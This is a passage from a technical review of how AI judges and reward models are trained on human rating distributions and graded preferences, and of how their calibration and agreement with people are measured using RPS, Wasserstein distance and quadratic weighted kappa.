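Chen and colleagues also added an adversarial step, because a histogram from a few raters is a noisy estimate of what people in general think. Before each update, the program changes the histogram, within a fixed limit, in the direction that most increases the loss, and then trains the judge on the result. This raises the target probabilities of the ratings that the judge underestimates most relative to the votes. In the example, if the judge gives 4 too little probability, the target for 4 can rise from .67 to at most .84.

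The table shows their results on SummEval. KL is the divergence from the human histogram (lower is better), and accuracy is how often the judge's most probable rating matched the most common human rating.

| Training | Qwen2.5: KL | Qwen2.5: accuracy | Llama-3.1: KL | Llama-3.1: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 22.7% | 3.60 | 29.5% |
| Most common rating only | 0.74 | 45.8% | 0.59 | 45.9% |
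| Histogram, no adversarial step | 0.64 | 46.6% | 0.62 | 45.9% |
| Full method | 0.52 | 46.6% | 0.51 | 47.8% |

Compared with training on the most common rating, training on the histogram without the adversarial step improved Qwen's distribution but made Llama's slightly worse. The full method was best for both, though it improved accuracy by two points at most. On MNLI, a language-inference dataset with five votes per item, training on the histogram cut Qwen's KL from 0.74 to 0.25, and the adversarial step reduced it further to 0.23. On MT-Bench, the histogram alone made almost no difference, probably because many pairs have only one vote, so the histogram and the most common rating are the same.

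The SummEval results warrant caution. Chen and colleagues describe the dataset as including ratings from both experts and crowd workers. Lyu and colleagues used only the three experts' ratings, because the five crowd ratings were identical copies in 807 of the 1,600 records and the crowd's mean ratings were almost uncorrelated with the experts'. If Chen and colleagues trained on both groups, their judges partly learned to reproduce defective data.

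#### What the replication can show

Lyu and colleagues had no code from Chen and colleagues, so they wrote their own version and trained it on all 14 of their benchmarks. It uses adapters, small trainable matrices attached to the weights in all 28 blocks of the main judge. These contain 10.1 million trainable numbers, about 88 times as many as HRS. The adapters reached a mean Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.338, compared with 0.352 for HRS, and did better on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. On the eleven ordinal ones, the published results average as follows:

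| Trainable part | Loss | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to one layer | Cross-entropy, smoothed histogram | 0.389 |
| Correction to one layer | RPS, individual ratings | 0.370 |
| Adapters in every block | KL and most common rating, adversarial step | 0.357 |
| Adapters in every block | RPS, individual ratings | not tested |

The adapters have the best result in the table and were trained with a nominal loss, but this does not show that a nominal loss is better than the RPS. The adapters can change far more of the judge's computation than HRS can, and their loss includes an adversarial step and an unsmoothed histogram, which the cross-entropy version of HRS lacks. Only the missing fourth row, adapters trained with the RPS, would show whether the RPS still helps when training can change this much of the judge.

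The two nominal rows differ by 0.032, while the results for HRS under the two losses differ by only 0.019. How much of the judge is trainable may therefore matter more than the loss, although the nominal rows also differ in the details of their targets. The adapters lead on the RPS as well as on the Jensen-Shannon distance. On HelpSteer2 their RPS was 0.616, against 0.638 for HRS trained on the RPS and 0.649 for HRS trained on cross-entropy.

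With only 100 training answers, the order changed, and HRS with the RPS beat the adapters on SummEval coherence (an RPS of 0.576 against 0.602) and on FLASK (0.566 against 0.575). The ordinal loss might explain this, but so might HRS having fewer weights to fit.

### Correlation with mean human ratings

HRS also raised the correlation between the judge's expected scores and people's mean ratings, although it did not train on the means. These are average Spearman correlations over the eleven ordinal benchmarks:

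| Version of the judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.449 | 0.342 |
| Steering with RPS | 0.579 | 0.502 |
| Adapters with the nominal loss | 0.630 | 0.634 |

The increase from 0.449 to 0.579 combines the effects of the steering method, the human ratings it learned from and the RPS. Lyu and colleagues give no correlations for HRS trained with cross-entropy, so their results don't show how much the RPS contributed. The adapters at least show that a judge can reach a higher correlation without an ordinal loss.

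There is also a mathematical reason to expect the loss to matter little here. With $F_k$ for the judge's cumulative probabilities and $G_k$ for the raters' cumulative shares, the gap between the two means is

$$\text{human mean} - \text{expected score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (F_k - G_k)$$

The RPS squares and adds up these same gaps. Since the two versions of HRS had almost the same RPS, their expected scores were probably about equally accurate. This isn't certain, because gaps of opposite sign cancel in the mean but not in the RPS, and a rank correlation depends on more than the size of the errors.

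Part of the improvement also comes from having more human ratings to learn from. SAJA, the best rival method that left the judge's weights frozen, reached 0.474 on Qwen with at most 1,500 labelled answers per benchmark. HRS used the whole training set, which was 14,190 answers for HelpSteer2. The comparison is fairer on SummEval coherence, where only 960 training answers were available. There HRS raised the correlation from 0.407 to 0.666, while the better version of SAJA reached 0.516. On Topical-Chat's use of context, HRS raised the correlation only from 0.614 to 0.618.

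## Reward models trained on graded preferences, and steps of unequal size

Many reward models learn from comparisons of two answers instead of ratings of one. Some datasets record only which answer a person preferred, and others also record by how much. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked three to five people which answer in each pair was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The label, from −3 to 3, was the rounded mean of the three most similar grades. The researchers left the 22% of pairs labeled 0 out of training.

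These grades are ordinal, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" may be smaller than the step from "better" to "much better". The RPS and squared error treat the steps as equal by default, and critics object that nobody has checked whether they are. Work on graded preferences offers a way to estimate the step sizes from data.

### What the usual loss does with a grade

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to the field, describes the Bradley-Terry model as the canonical basis for a reward model. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference $s$ between the two numbers determines the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

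$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The loss is $-\log \sigma(s)$ when the first answer wins. It doesn't include the grade, so training treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike, which *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticizes.

Developers have improvised three ways to use the grade. The margin loss, $-\log \sigma(s - m)$, subtracts a number $m$ from the difference $s$ between the two rewards, and $m$ is larger for a stronger preference. The scaled loss, $-m \log \sigma(s)$, multiplies the loss by $m$ instead. The soft-label loss replaces the target probability of 1 for the preferred response with a lower one, such as .75 for "slightly better" and .95 for "much better". The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart when the preferred response's reward is already higher by 1.

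| Loss | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin ($m$ = 1, 2, 3) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Scaled ($m$ = 1, 2, 3) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Soft label (.75, .85, .95) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only the soft-label loss reaches its minimum at a finite difference between the rewards, at 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94 for the three grades. The other losses keep falling as the rewards move further apart, even if the preference was slight.

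Every version depends on numbers that somebody picked. The scaled loss, for example, also assumes equal spacing between ratings, so one vote of "much better" cancels three votes of "slightly better" for the other answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the first three losses on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the three losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, respectively. Using the grade therefore raised the score by about a point at best, and the choice between the margin and scaled losses mattered as much as the choice to use the grade at all.

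### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced the hand-picked numbers with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They keep the reward difference $s$ and cut the number line into seven intervals, one for each grade from −3 to 3. The six cut points, called thresholds, are learned together with the rewards. If a grade's interval runs from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

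$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

where $\sigma(\infty) = 1$ and $\sigma(-\infty) = 0$.

Suppose the thresholds are −3.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the reward difference is 2. (These values are invented for illustration.)

| Grade of the first answer | Interval | Probability | Loss if a person chose this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | above 3.5 | .182 | 1.70 |
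| Better | 1.5 to 3.5 | .440 | 0.82 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | .195 | 1.63 |
| No preference | −0.5 to 0.5 | .107 | 2.24 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | .047 | 3.07 |
| Worse | −3.5 to −1.5 | .025 | 3.68 |
| Much worse | below −3.5 | .004 | 5.50 |

The last column shows ordinary cross-entropy. This is a nominal penalty, but here it rises steadily as the human grade gets further from the prediction, because the model derives all seven probabilities from a single reward difference. The model therefore can't put .40 on "much better" and .40 on "much worse" with little in between, as a judge with a separate logit for each rating can. So a developer can get sensitivity to distance without changing the penalty, but the model can't represent raters who split into camps.

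For any grade except the two extremes, the gradient also moves the reward difference towards the middle of that grade's interval. In the example, a label of "slightly better" would pull the difference down from 2 towards 1, whereas the margin and scaled losses would push it up.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an "all-threshold" loss, which adds up the penalties at all the thresholds. With the logistic penalty they chose, it resembles the RPS but uses a log score instead of a Brier score at each threshold. Their experiments therefore compare a nominal penalty with a distance-sensitive one, using the same ordinal model.

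### Results against hand-set margins

They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, then measured how often each chose the better of two answers on RewardBench and a similar test, RM-Bench. These are the average scores over the six combinations of model and dataset:

| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8 | 75.4 |
| Scaled | 62.0 | 76.8 |
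| Soft label | 59.9 | 73.8 |
| Cross-entropy, symmetric thresholds | 63.8 | 78.5 |
| Cross-entropy, free thresholds | 60.1 | 75.1 |
| All-threshold, free thresholds | 60.7 | 75.3 |

Symmetric thresholds make "slightly worse" the mirror image of "slightly better", which leaves three numbers to learn instead of six. That version did best in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and on average it beat the best hand-set loss by 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 1.7 points on RewardBench. Without symmetry, the learned thresholds did no better than hand-set margins.

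The drop of more than three points is more likely to come from chance differences between training runs than from the three extra numbers, which were fitted to thousands of pairs. Each result comes from a single random seed. If chance does explain the drop, it could also explain the lead over the hand-set losses.

The last two rows isolate the effect of the penalty. With all three models and on both tests, the all-threshold loss beat cross-entropy after training on HelpSteer2, by 2.4 points on average, but lost to it after training on HelpSteer3, by 1.7. However, the all-threshold formula as printed gives "no preference" and "slightly better" the same loss, and shifts the stronger positive grades down by one interval. If the code does the same, this was not a fair test of a distance-sensitive penalty.

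Afsharrad and colleagues left plain Bradley-Terry out of the main comparison but compared its mistakes with those of the symmetric ordinal model. On RewardBench, Bradley-Terry chose the wrong answer 433 times and the ordinal model 282 times. When they were wrong, the average gap between the two answers' rewards was 3.83 for Bradley-Terry and 0.50 for the ordinal model. The difference in gaps is less impressive than it looks, because ordinal training keeps the thresholds small, which keeps the rewards small too. Multiplying all the Bradley-Terry rewards by 0.13 would reduce its average gap to about 0.50 without changing any of its choices.

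Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to finished reward models, to test whether thresholds have to be learned during training. On 448 test pairs, these models predicted the exact grade 11% to 16% of the time and came within one step 37% to 49% of the time. Joint training achieved 30% and 73%. The sizes of the datasets imply that the researchers kept the pairs with no overall preference. In the full HelpSteer2 data, always guessing "no preference" would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one step for about 55%. The fitted thresholds did worse than this constant guess, so the fitting probably failed, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether joint training is necessary.

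In the most revealing test, moving every grade one step up or down at random left the average RewardBench score at 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the learned thresholds absorbing a systematic bias, but errors that go up and down equally often are not a systematic bias. A simpler explanation is that choosing the better answer depends mainly on the direction of the preference, which a one-step shift can obscure but never reverse. The model also predicted the grades of uncorrupted validation pairs about as accurately as before, probably because upward and downward errors roughly cancel out. Replacing half of the labels with random grades, which reverses many of the preferences, lowered the score to 75.7.

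### Are the steps equal?

Learning the thresholds partly addresses the equal-spacing objection. In the worked example, "slightly better" covers one unit of reward difference and "better" covers two, and nobody had to choose those widths. The widths still depend on the model's assumptions, including the shape of the logistic curve and the penalty that keeps the thresholds small. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test a version with equally spaced thresholds, so their results don't show how much unequal steps matter.

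Wang and colleagues' data allow a rough check, because the same people also rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Of the slight preferences, 58% went with a one-point gap between the two ratings, and 93% of strong preferences went with a gap of three or four points. The preference grades and the rating gaps had a correlation of 0.90, so counting steps has some support. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, people still consistently preferred one answer. Each rating covers a range of quality, so two answers one rating apart may be barely different or almost two full steps apart.

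A reward model can also avoid assigning sizes to the steps between ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that produces a rating distribution for each answer. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the other, and a one-step difference counts as much as a five-step difference. These comparisons don't tie the ratings to absolute quality, so the method can also use labels of good, normal or bad to link parts of the scale to it. On three benchmarks, those labels raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size.

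### Strict judges and the Rasch model

One set of thresholds for everybody assumes that all raters divide the scale in the same places. Manwani, Elamparithy and Taneja (2025), in *DFORD*, point out that people differ in where they separate "agree" from "strongly agree". The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, allows for one kind of difference. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it to 17 judges that rated news summaries from 1 to 5:

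$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating } c+1)}{P(\text{rating } c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho$ is the severity of the judge, and $\delta$ is how hard it is to score well on the aspect being rated, such as coherence. The threshold $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of the step from $c$ to $c+1$. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) defines a threshold as the point where two neighbouring ratings are equally likely. The four thresholds can be any distance apart.

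Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that leaderboards should use this model instead of averaging judges' scores. They make two complaints about averages. One is that a model can rank higher merely because its judge was lenient. Suppose the thresholds are −2, −1, 0 and 3, and $\delta$ is 0:

| Answers from | Quality | Judge's severity | Average rating |
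|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.0 | 1 (strict) | 3.26 |
| Model Y | 0.5 | 0 (lenient) | 3.55 |

X is better but has the lower average. With the lenient judge, it would have averaged 3.78. Collecting more ratings from the same two judges would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

AI judges differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges scored the same 977 essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it. Correlation and weighted kappa don't show where in that range a judge falls.

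They also object that averaging treats the steps between ordinal scores as equal. Citing Liddell and Kruschke, they say this can reverse the estimated effects. Suppose one model's answers are rated 4, 4 and 4, and another's are rated 3, 3 and 5. The first has the higher mean, but if the step from 4 to 5 is four times as large as the step from 3 to 4, the second is better on average.

The Rasch model would not correct this reversal. In its formula, the probability of a rating of $k$ is proportional to $e^{k\theta}$ times terms that don't involve $\theta$. Multiplying the probabilities of a model's ratings gives a factor of $e^{\theta \times \text{total}}$, so the estimate of $\theta$ depends on the ratings only through their total. If the same judges rate every model on the same prompts, the Rasch model and the plain average always rank the models in the same order, and the thresholds change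 only how far apart the models are. The Rasch model therefore helps most when different judges rate different models, which is Katoch and colleagues' first complaint.

Their own evidence doesn't settle how much either problem matters. On MT-Bench, correcting for answer position, answer length and GPT-4's preference for related models changed the order of about one in ten pairs of models. They don't report estimates of severity or thresholds from that data.

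Rasch thresholds can also reveal steps that don't work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, most with five possible responses. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order. If the step from 3 to 4 is harder than the step from 4 to 5, there is no level of hatefulness at which 4 is the most likely rating. An error of one step then has no clear meaning, and merging ratings makes more sense than choosing a distance between them. The models still agreed closely on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

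The model also assumes that a stricter judge needs higher quality for every rating but that the sizes of the steps stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* found in an exploratory analysis that severity varied with essay quality, so a single correction will not be enough for some judges.

### Weighting the cut-offs

An evaluator who has an estimate of the step sizes can build it into the RPS, which adds up a squared gap at each cut-off. With a weight $w_k$ on the cut-off between $k$ and $k+1$, it becomes

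$$\mathrm{RPS}_w = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} w_k\,(F_k - \mathbf{1}[y \le k])^2$$

If a judge is certain of the wrong rating, its penalty is the sum of the weights between that rating and the correct one, so each weight is the size of a step. The weighted score is still strictly proper if every weight is above zero.

Learned thresholds supply some of these weights. If the thresholds for a five-point scale are −3, −1, 0 and 3, the intervals for ratings 2, 3 and 4 have midpoints of −2, −0.5 and 1.5, so the steps between them are 1.5 and 2. The intervals for ratings 1 and 5 have no midpoint because each is unbounded on one side, so the weights for the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 need a further assumption.

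Step sizes are only one source of weights. The decisions that people make with the ratings are another. If a developer releases answers rated 4 or above and does nothing else with the rating, only the cut-off between 3 and 4 matters. Putting a weight of 1 there and 0 elsewhere leaves

$$(F_3 - \mathbf{1}[y \le 3])^2 = (q - \mathbf{1}[y \ge 4])^2$$

where $q = 1 - F_3$ is the judge's probability that the answer passes. This is the Brier score for a pass/fail forecast. (The version that also counts the probability of failing is twice as large.) It is no longer strictly proper for the whole distribution, since it ignores how the judge divides probability among 1, 2 and 3, but it still rewards an honest probability of passing.

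### A near miss on the wrong side of the pass mark

Suppose the true rating of an answer is 3. One judge is certain it is a 4, and another is certain it is a 1.

| | Judge says 4 | Judge says 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |
| Brier score over five ratings | 2 | 2 |
| RPS, equal weights | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error | 1 | 4 |
| RPS, all weight on the pass mark | 1 | 0 |
| What the developer does | releases a bad answer | correctly withholds it |

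The usual distance-sensitive penalties are smaller for the judge that caused the mistake, and the nominal ones are the same for both judges. Only the last penalty is larger for the judge that caused the mistake. The weights could be less extreme, because the near miss gets the larger penalty whenever the weight on the pass mark is larger than the weights on the two lower cut-offs combined.

Graded preferences have the same problem. Mistaking "slightly better" for "slightly worse" is an error of two steps, and so is mistaking it for "much better", but only the first error changes which answer wins. RewardBench checks only which answer wins, which helps explain why moving every grade by one step lowered the score of Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model so little.

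Weights on cut-offs penalize passing a 3 and failing a 4 equally, but the developer may care more about one of these errors. If releasing a bad answer does four times as much harm as withholding a good one, the developer should release an answer only when its probability of passing is above .80, and should compare judges by the harm that results from following this rule.

Putting all the weight on one cut-off also makes more sense for evaluation than for training. A judge trained that way learns nothing from the difference between a 1 and a 3, and would need retraining if the pass mark changed. A developer with few labels could keep some weight on every cut-off during training, then put it all on the pass mark when choosing between trained judges.

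The right distance between two ratings therefore depends on how people use them. Equal weights suit a judge whose users will set pass marks that its developer can't predict. A developer who averages ratings to compare models needs numbers that reflect the actual size of each step, while a developer who only picks the better of two answers needs the ratings to be in the right order. If the only pass mark is 4, a 3 and a 4 may be further apart than a 1 and a 3.

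## Correcting a judge's scale and measuring its agreement with people

A developer can sometimes correct a judge that is consistently too generous without retraining it. The developer collects human ratings for a few hundred answers, compares them with the judge's, and works out a rule that converts each of the judge's ratings into one closer to what people would give. Researchers call this post-hoc calibration. Unlike the steering method of Lyu and colleagues, it doesn't change the model's internals, so it also works with commercial judges that return only a written rating.

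Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 calibration methods in *Quantiles, Not Points*. They favour streaming quantile matching, which adapts a technique exam boards use to put two versions of a test on one scale. "Streaming" means the calibration rule is updated after every new human label.

### From the judge's quantiles to people's

Let $F_J(j)$ be the share of all answers that the judge rated $j$ or lower, and let $F_H(h)$ be the same for people. The map sends each of the judge's ratings to the lowest human rating that covers at least as large a share:

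$$g(j) = \min\{h : F_H(h) \ge F_J(j)\}$$

Suppose a judge rates 60% of answers 5, while people rate only 10% of them 5.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's share | 0 | 0 | .10 | .30 | .60 |
| Judge's share at or below | 0 | 0 | .10 | .40 | 1 |
| People's share | .10 | .20 | .30 | .30 | .10 |
| People's share at or below | .10 | .30 | .60 | .90 | 1 |

The judge rated 10% of answers 3 or lower, and people rated 10% of them 1, so a 3 becomes a 1. The judge rated 40% of answers 4 or lower, and people's ratings don't cover 40% until 3, so a 4 becomes a 3. A 5 stays a 5. The Wasserstein distance between the judge's shares and people's falls from 1.4 to 0.9. (Earlier sections used this distance to compare two distributions for one answer. Here it compares the shares over a whole set of answers.)

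Much of the remaining distance comes from the judge's 5s. The map uses only the rating, so it gives every 5 the same corrected value, although people would have rated some of those items 3, some 4 and some 5.

The map can be improved for a five-point scale. Subasic and colleagues describe it as the exact solution to the problem of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and this is true of continuous scores. On a five-point scale, however, each rating covers a block of quantiles, and the formula uses only the top of the block. The judge's highest rating therefore always becomes the highest rating that people used, however often the judge gives it. In the example, the judge's 5s run from the 40% to the 100% mark. The median human rating over that range is 4, so changing the 5s to 4s would bring the judge's shares closer to the human ones.

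One alternative method allows only a straight-line correction of the judge's rating $j$, $aj + b$, and chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the KL divergence between the distributions of corrected ratings and people's ratings. If the corrected ratings must be whole numbers, the best line in this example subtracts 1 from every rating.

| Map | 3 becomes | 4 becomes | 5 becomes | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
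| No correction | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Quantile map, top of each block | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Straight line with the lowest KL divergence | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Quantile map, middle of each block | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

The last row shows the best result any order-preserving map can achieve here. If Subasic and colleagues' code follows their printed formula, a judge that gives too many 5s will still have all of them after correction. Girrbach and colleagues found that judges' ratings cluster near the top of the scale.

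A second version of quantile matching uses the judge's whole distribution for each answer. It converts every rating in the distribution and leaves the probabilities unchanged. With the map in the example, an answer with .60 on 5 and .40 on 4 would have .60 on 5 and .40 on 3, for a mean of 4.2, while an answer with all its probability on 5 would keep a mean of 5. This version therefore gives different scores to some answers that have the same most probable rating.

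### Results on five datasets

The main tests used GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B as judges. They rated answers from BiGGen Bench, FLASK, HelpSteer2, SummEval and UPHELD (a set of multi-turn conversations), producing 62,621 ratings on scales from 1 to 5. Subasic and colleagues held back 30% of the data for testing and ran each set-up three times. The table gives medians for some of the methods. The first row is approximate because it is calculated from the percentage improvements they report.

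| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Quantile matching on whole distributions | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Average of the nearest labelled examples | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Straight line fitted by KL divergence | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

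Quantile matching reduced the mean absolute error by 31% and the Wasserstein distance by 28%. The KL-fitted line did worse on all three measures and came last in the overall ranking. Subasic and colleagues attribute this to the KL divergence, which ignores the distance between ratings, and to the restriction to a straight line.

The restriction can't be the whole explanation, because linear regression also fits a straight line and had a much lower mean absolute error. But linear regression uses pairs of ratings for the same answer, while the KL method uses only the overall share of each rating. Isolating the effect of distance would require fitting the same kind of map twice, once with each measure. In the worked example, the KL-fitted line does better than the quantile map even on Wasserstein distance.

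Calibration needed few labels. For methods that fit all their labels at once, ten times as many labels reduced the mean absolute error by only 4.3%. For methods that update as labels arrive, stopping after 200 typically gave a result 5% to 6% worse than the best point in the run. The exception was BiGGen Bench, where no method calibrated judges well. Its rubric changes from prompt to prompt, so a 4 may mean different things on different prompts, and a single map can't correct for that.

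The median Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Most of the maps largely preserve the ranking of answers, because a map that never decreases can create ties but can't reverse the order of two answers. The correlation also stayed the same for methods without that guarantee. Calibration therefore helps a developer who applies a pass mark or reports average ratings, but it does little for one who uses the judge to pick the better of two answers.

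An order-preserving map also can't help a judge that measures the wrong thing. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate the quality implied by each judge's ratings. For the coherence of news summaries, the estimates rose steadily with the human score for every judge, though at different rates. For the visual quality of edited images, they levelled off or fell in places. Choi and colleagues call the difference in rates a mismatch of scale, which the map can correct, and the failure to rise steadily a gap in validity.

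### Does the measure favour the method?

Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that quantile matching optimises the same distance they use to evaluate it. It had a clear lead on that distance, but several other methods did about as well or slightly better on mean absolute error and exact match.

The choice of measure doesn't fully explain quantile matching's success. In the paper's results table, quantile matching came first in seven of the 15 combinations of dataset and measure, though the paper's conclusion gives the number as eleven. Only five of the 15 combinations use Wasserstein distance, so at least two of the seven wins came on other measures.

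Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that best predicts the human ratings by squared error. It tied for the best exact match, but its Wasserstein distance was worse than the uncorrected judge's. Minimizing squared error unavoidably conflicts with matching the distribution of human ratings. The table compares three ways of correcting the judge when human ratings have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$ with the judge's ratings.

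| Correction | Mean squared error | Error if $r = 0.5$ | Spread of the corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best straight line for predicting each rating | $(1 - r^2)\,\sigma^2$ | $0.75\,\sigma^2$ | $r\sigma$ |
| Straight line that matches people's mean and spread | $2(1 - r)\,\sigma^2$ | $1.00\,\sigma^2$ | $\sigma$ |
| Give every answer people's mean rating | $\sigma^2$ | $1.00\,\sigma^2$ | 0 |

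A weak judge predicts individual ratings best by staying close to the average, but this makes its ratings less spread out than people's, which Wasserstein distance penalises. Matching people's spread makes the individual predictions less accurate. With a correlation of 0.5, the squared error is no lower than if the judge had given every answer the average rating. The correlations in Subasic and colleagues' study were about this size. They don't report squared error, but quantile matching did not increase mean absolute error.

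Quantile matching is designed to give the right share of answers at each rating, so it suits a developer who wants to know what proportion of answers people would rate 5. Regression is better for a developer who wants the best guess of the rating people would give each answer.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

The Wasserstein distance between the overall shares of each rating doesn't depend on which answer got which rating. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. If a marker gives the same five marks in reverse order, the shares match exactly and the distance is zero, but the Spearman correlation is −1.

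Quadratic weighted kappa checks both the scale and the pairing. It is the most common measure in research on AI essay scoring, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of answers that the judge rated $i$ and people rated $j$. Let $E_{ij}$ be the share expected by chance, which is the judge's overall share of $i$ times people's overall share of $j$. Then

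$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

The numerator is the judge's mean squared error, and the denominator is the error it would have if its ratings were shuffled at random among the answers. The score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if the judge does no better than its shuffled ratings, and negative if it does worse.

Some algebra shows what kappa rewards. With $\mu$ for the means, $\sigma$ for the standard deviations and $r$ for the Pearson correlation,

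$$\kappa = r \times \frac{2\,\sigma_J\,\sigma_H}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_H^2 + (\mu_J - \mu_H)^2}$$

The fraction equals 1 when the judge's ratings have the same mean and spread as people's ratings, and is lower otherwise. Kappa is therefore the correlation, reduced by any difference in mean or spread. A judge that gives every answer the same rating gets a kappa of 0, even if that rating is often right.

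Kappa also depends heavily on how much people's ratings vary. Suppose people rate two sets of ten answers, giving each rating from 1 to 5 twice in the first set, and nine 5s and one 4 in the second. In both sets, the judge makes the same mistake, giving a 4 to one answer that people rated 5 and a 5 to one that they rated 4.

| | Varied answers | Mostly 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 80% | 80% |
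| Mean absolute error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.95 | −0.11 |

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, calls such results the kappa paradox. *Exposía* (2026), which covers academic writing, avoids the problem by leaving out the correction for chance. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) keeps kappa but also reports how often two raters are within one point of each other. The low kappa in the example is still useful, because the judge failed to find the one weaker answer, and a judge that always said 5 would have had an exact match of 90%.

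A kappa value also means little unless the reader knows which weights were used and how many items were rated. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven AI governance mechanisms on a four-point scale and differed by one step on two of them. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. If the raters had agreed on one more mechanism, the quadratic kappa would have been 0.87.

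### Two judges that swap places

Suppose people and two AI judges rate the same five answers. The first judge always rates one point too low. The second gets three answers exactly right but confuses the remaining two.

| Answer | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Strict judge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Erratic judge | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Which judge is better depends on the measure:

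| Measure | Strict judge | Erratic judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 60% | Erratic |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.8 | Erratic |
| Wasserstein distance between overall shares | 1.0 | 0 | Erratic |
| Jensen-Shannon distance between overall shares | 0.415 | 0 | Erratic |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.23 | Strict |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.05 | Strict |

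Mean absolute error and quadratic weighted kappa both account for distance, but they rank the two judges differently. Kappa squares each miss, so the erratic judge's two misses of two points add up to 8, while the strict judge's five misses of one point add up to 5.

Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distance lead to the same conclusion here because the erratic judge's shares are exactly right. They can lead to different conclusions about judges whose shares are wrong, since only Wasserstein distance takes the order of the ratings into account. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, chose Wasserstein distance for this reason when they compared models' answers to survey questions with people's.

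Quantile matching would correct all of the strict judge's ratings by adding a point to each, and would leave the erratic judge's ratings unchanged. The strict judge would then do better on exact match and mean absolute error as well. Rank correlation is therefore a better guide than error before calibration when a developer is choosing a judge to calibrate. Without calibration, the strict judge's offset matters, and correlation doesn't measure it. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports mean absolute error beside its correlations for that reason.

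### Real judges that swap places

The same thing happened when Yeadon and colleagues asked three models to mark scientific plots from 100 pieces of coursework for a physics module, some by students and some by AI. Each piece had 14 plots worth up to five marks apiece, and three people had already marked them.

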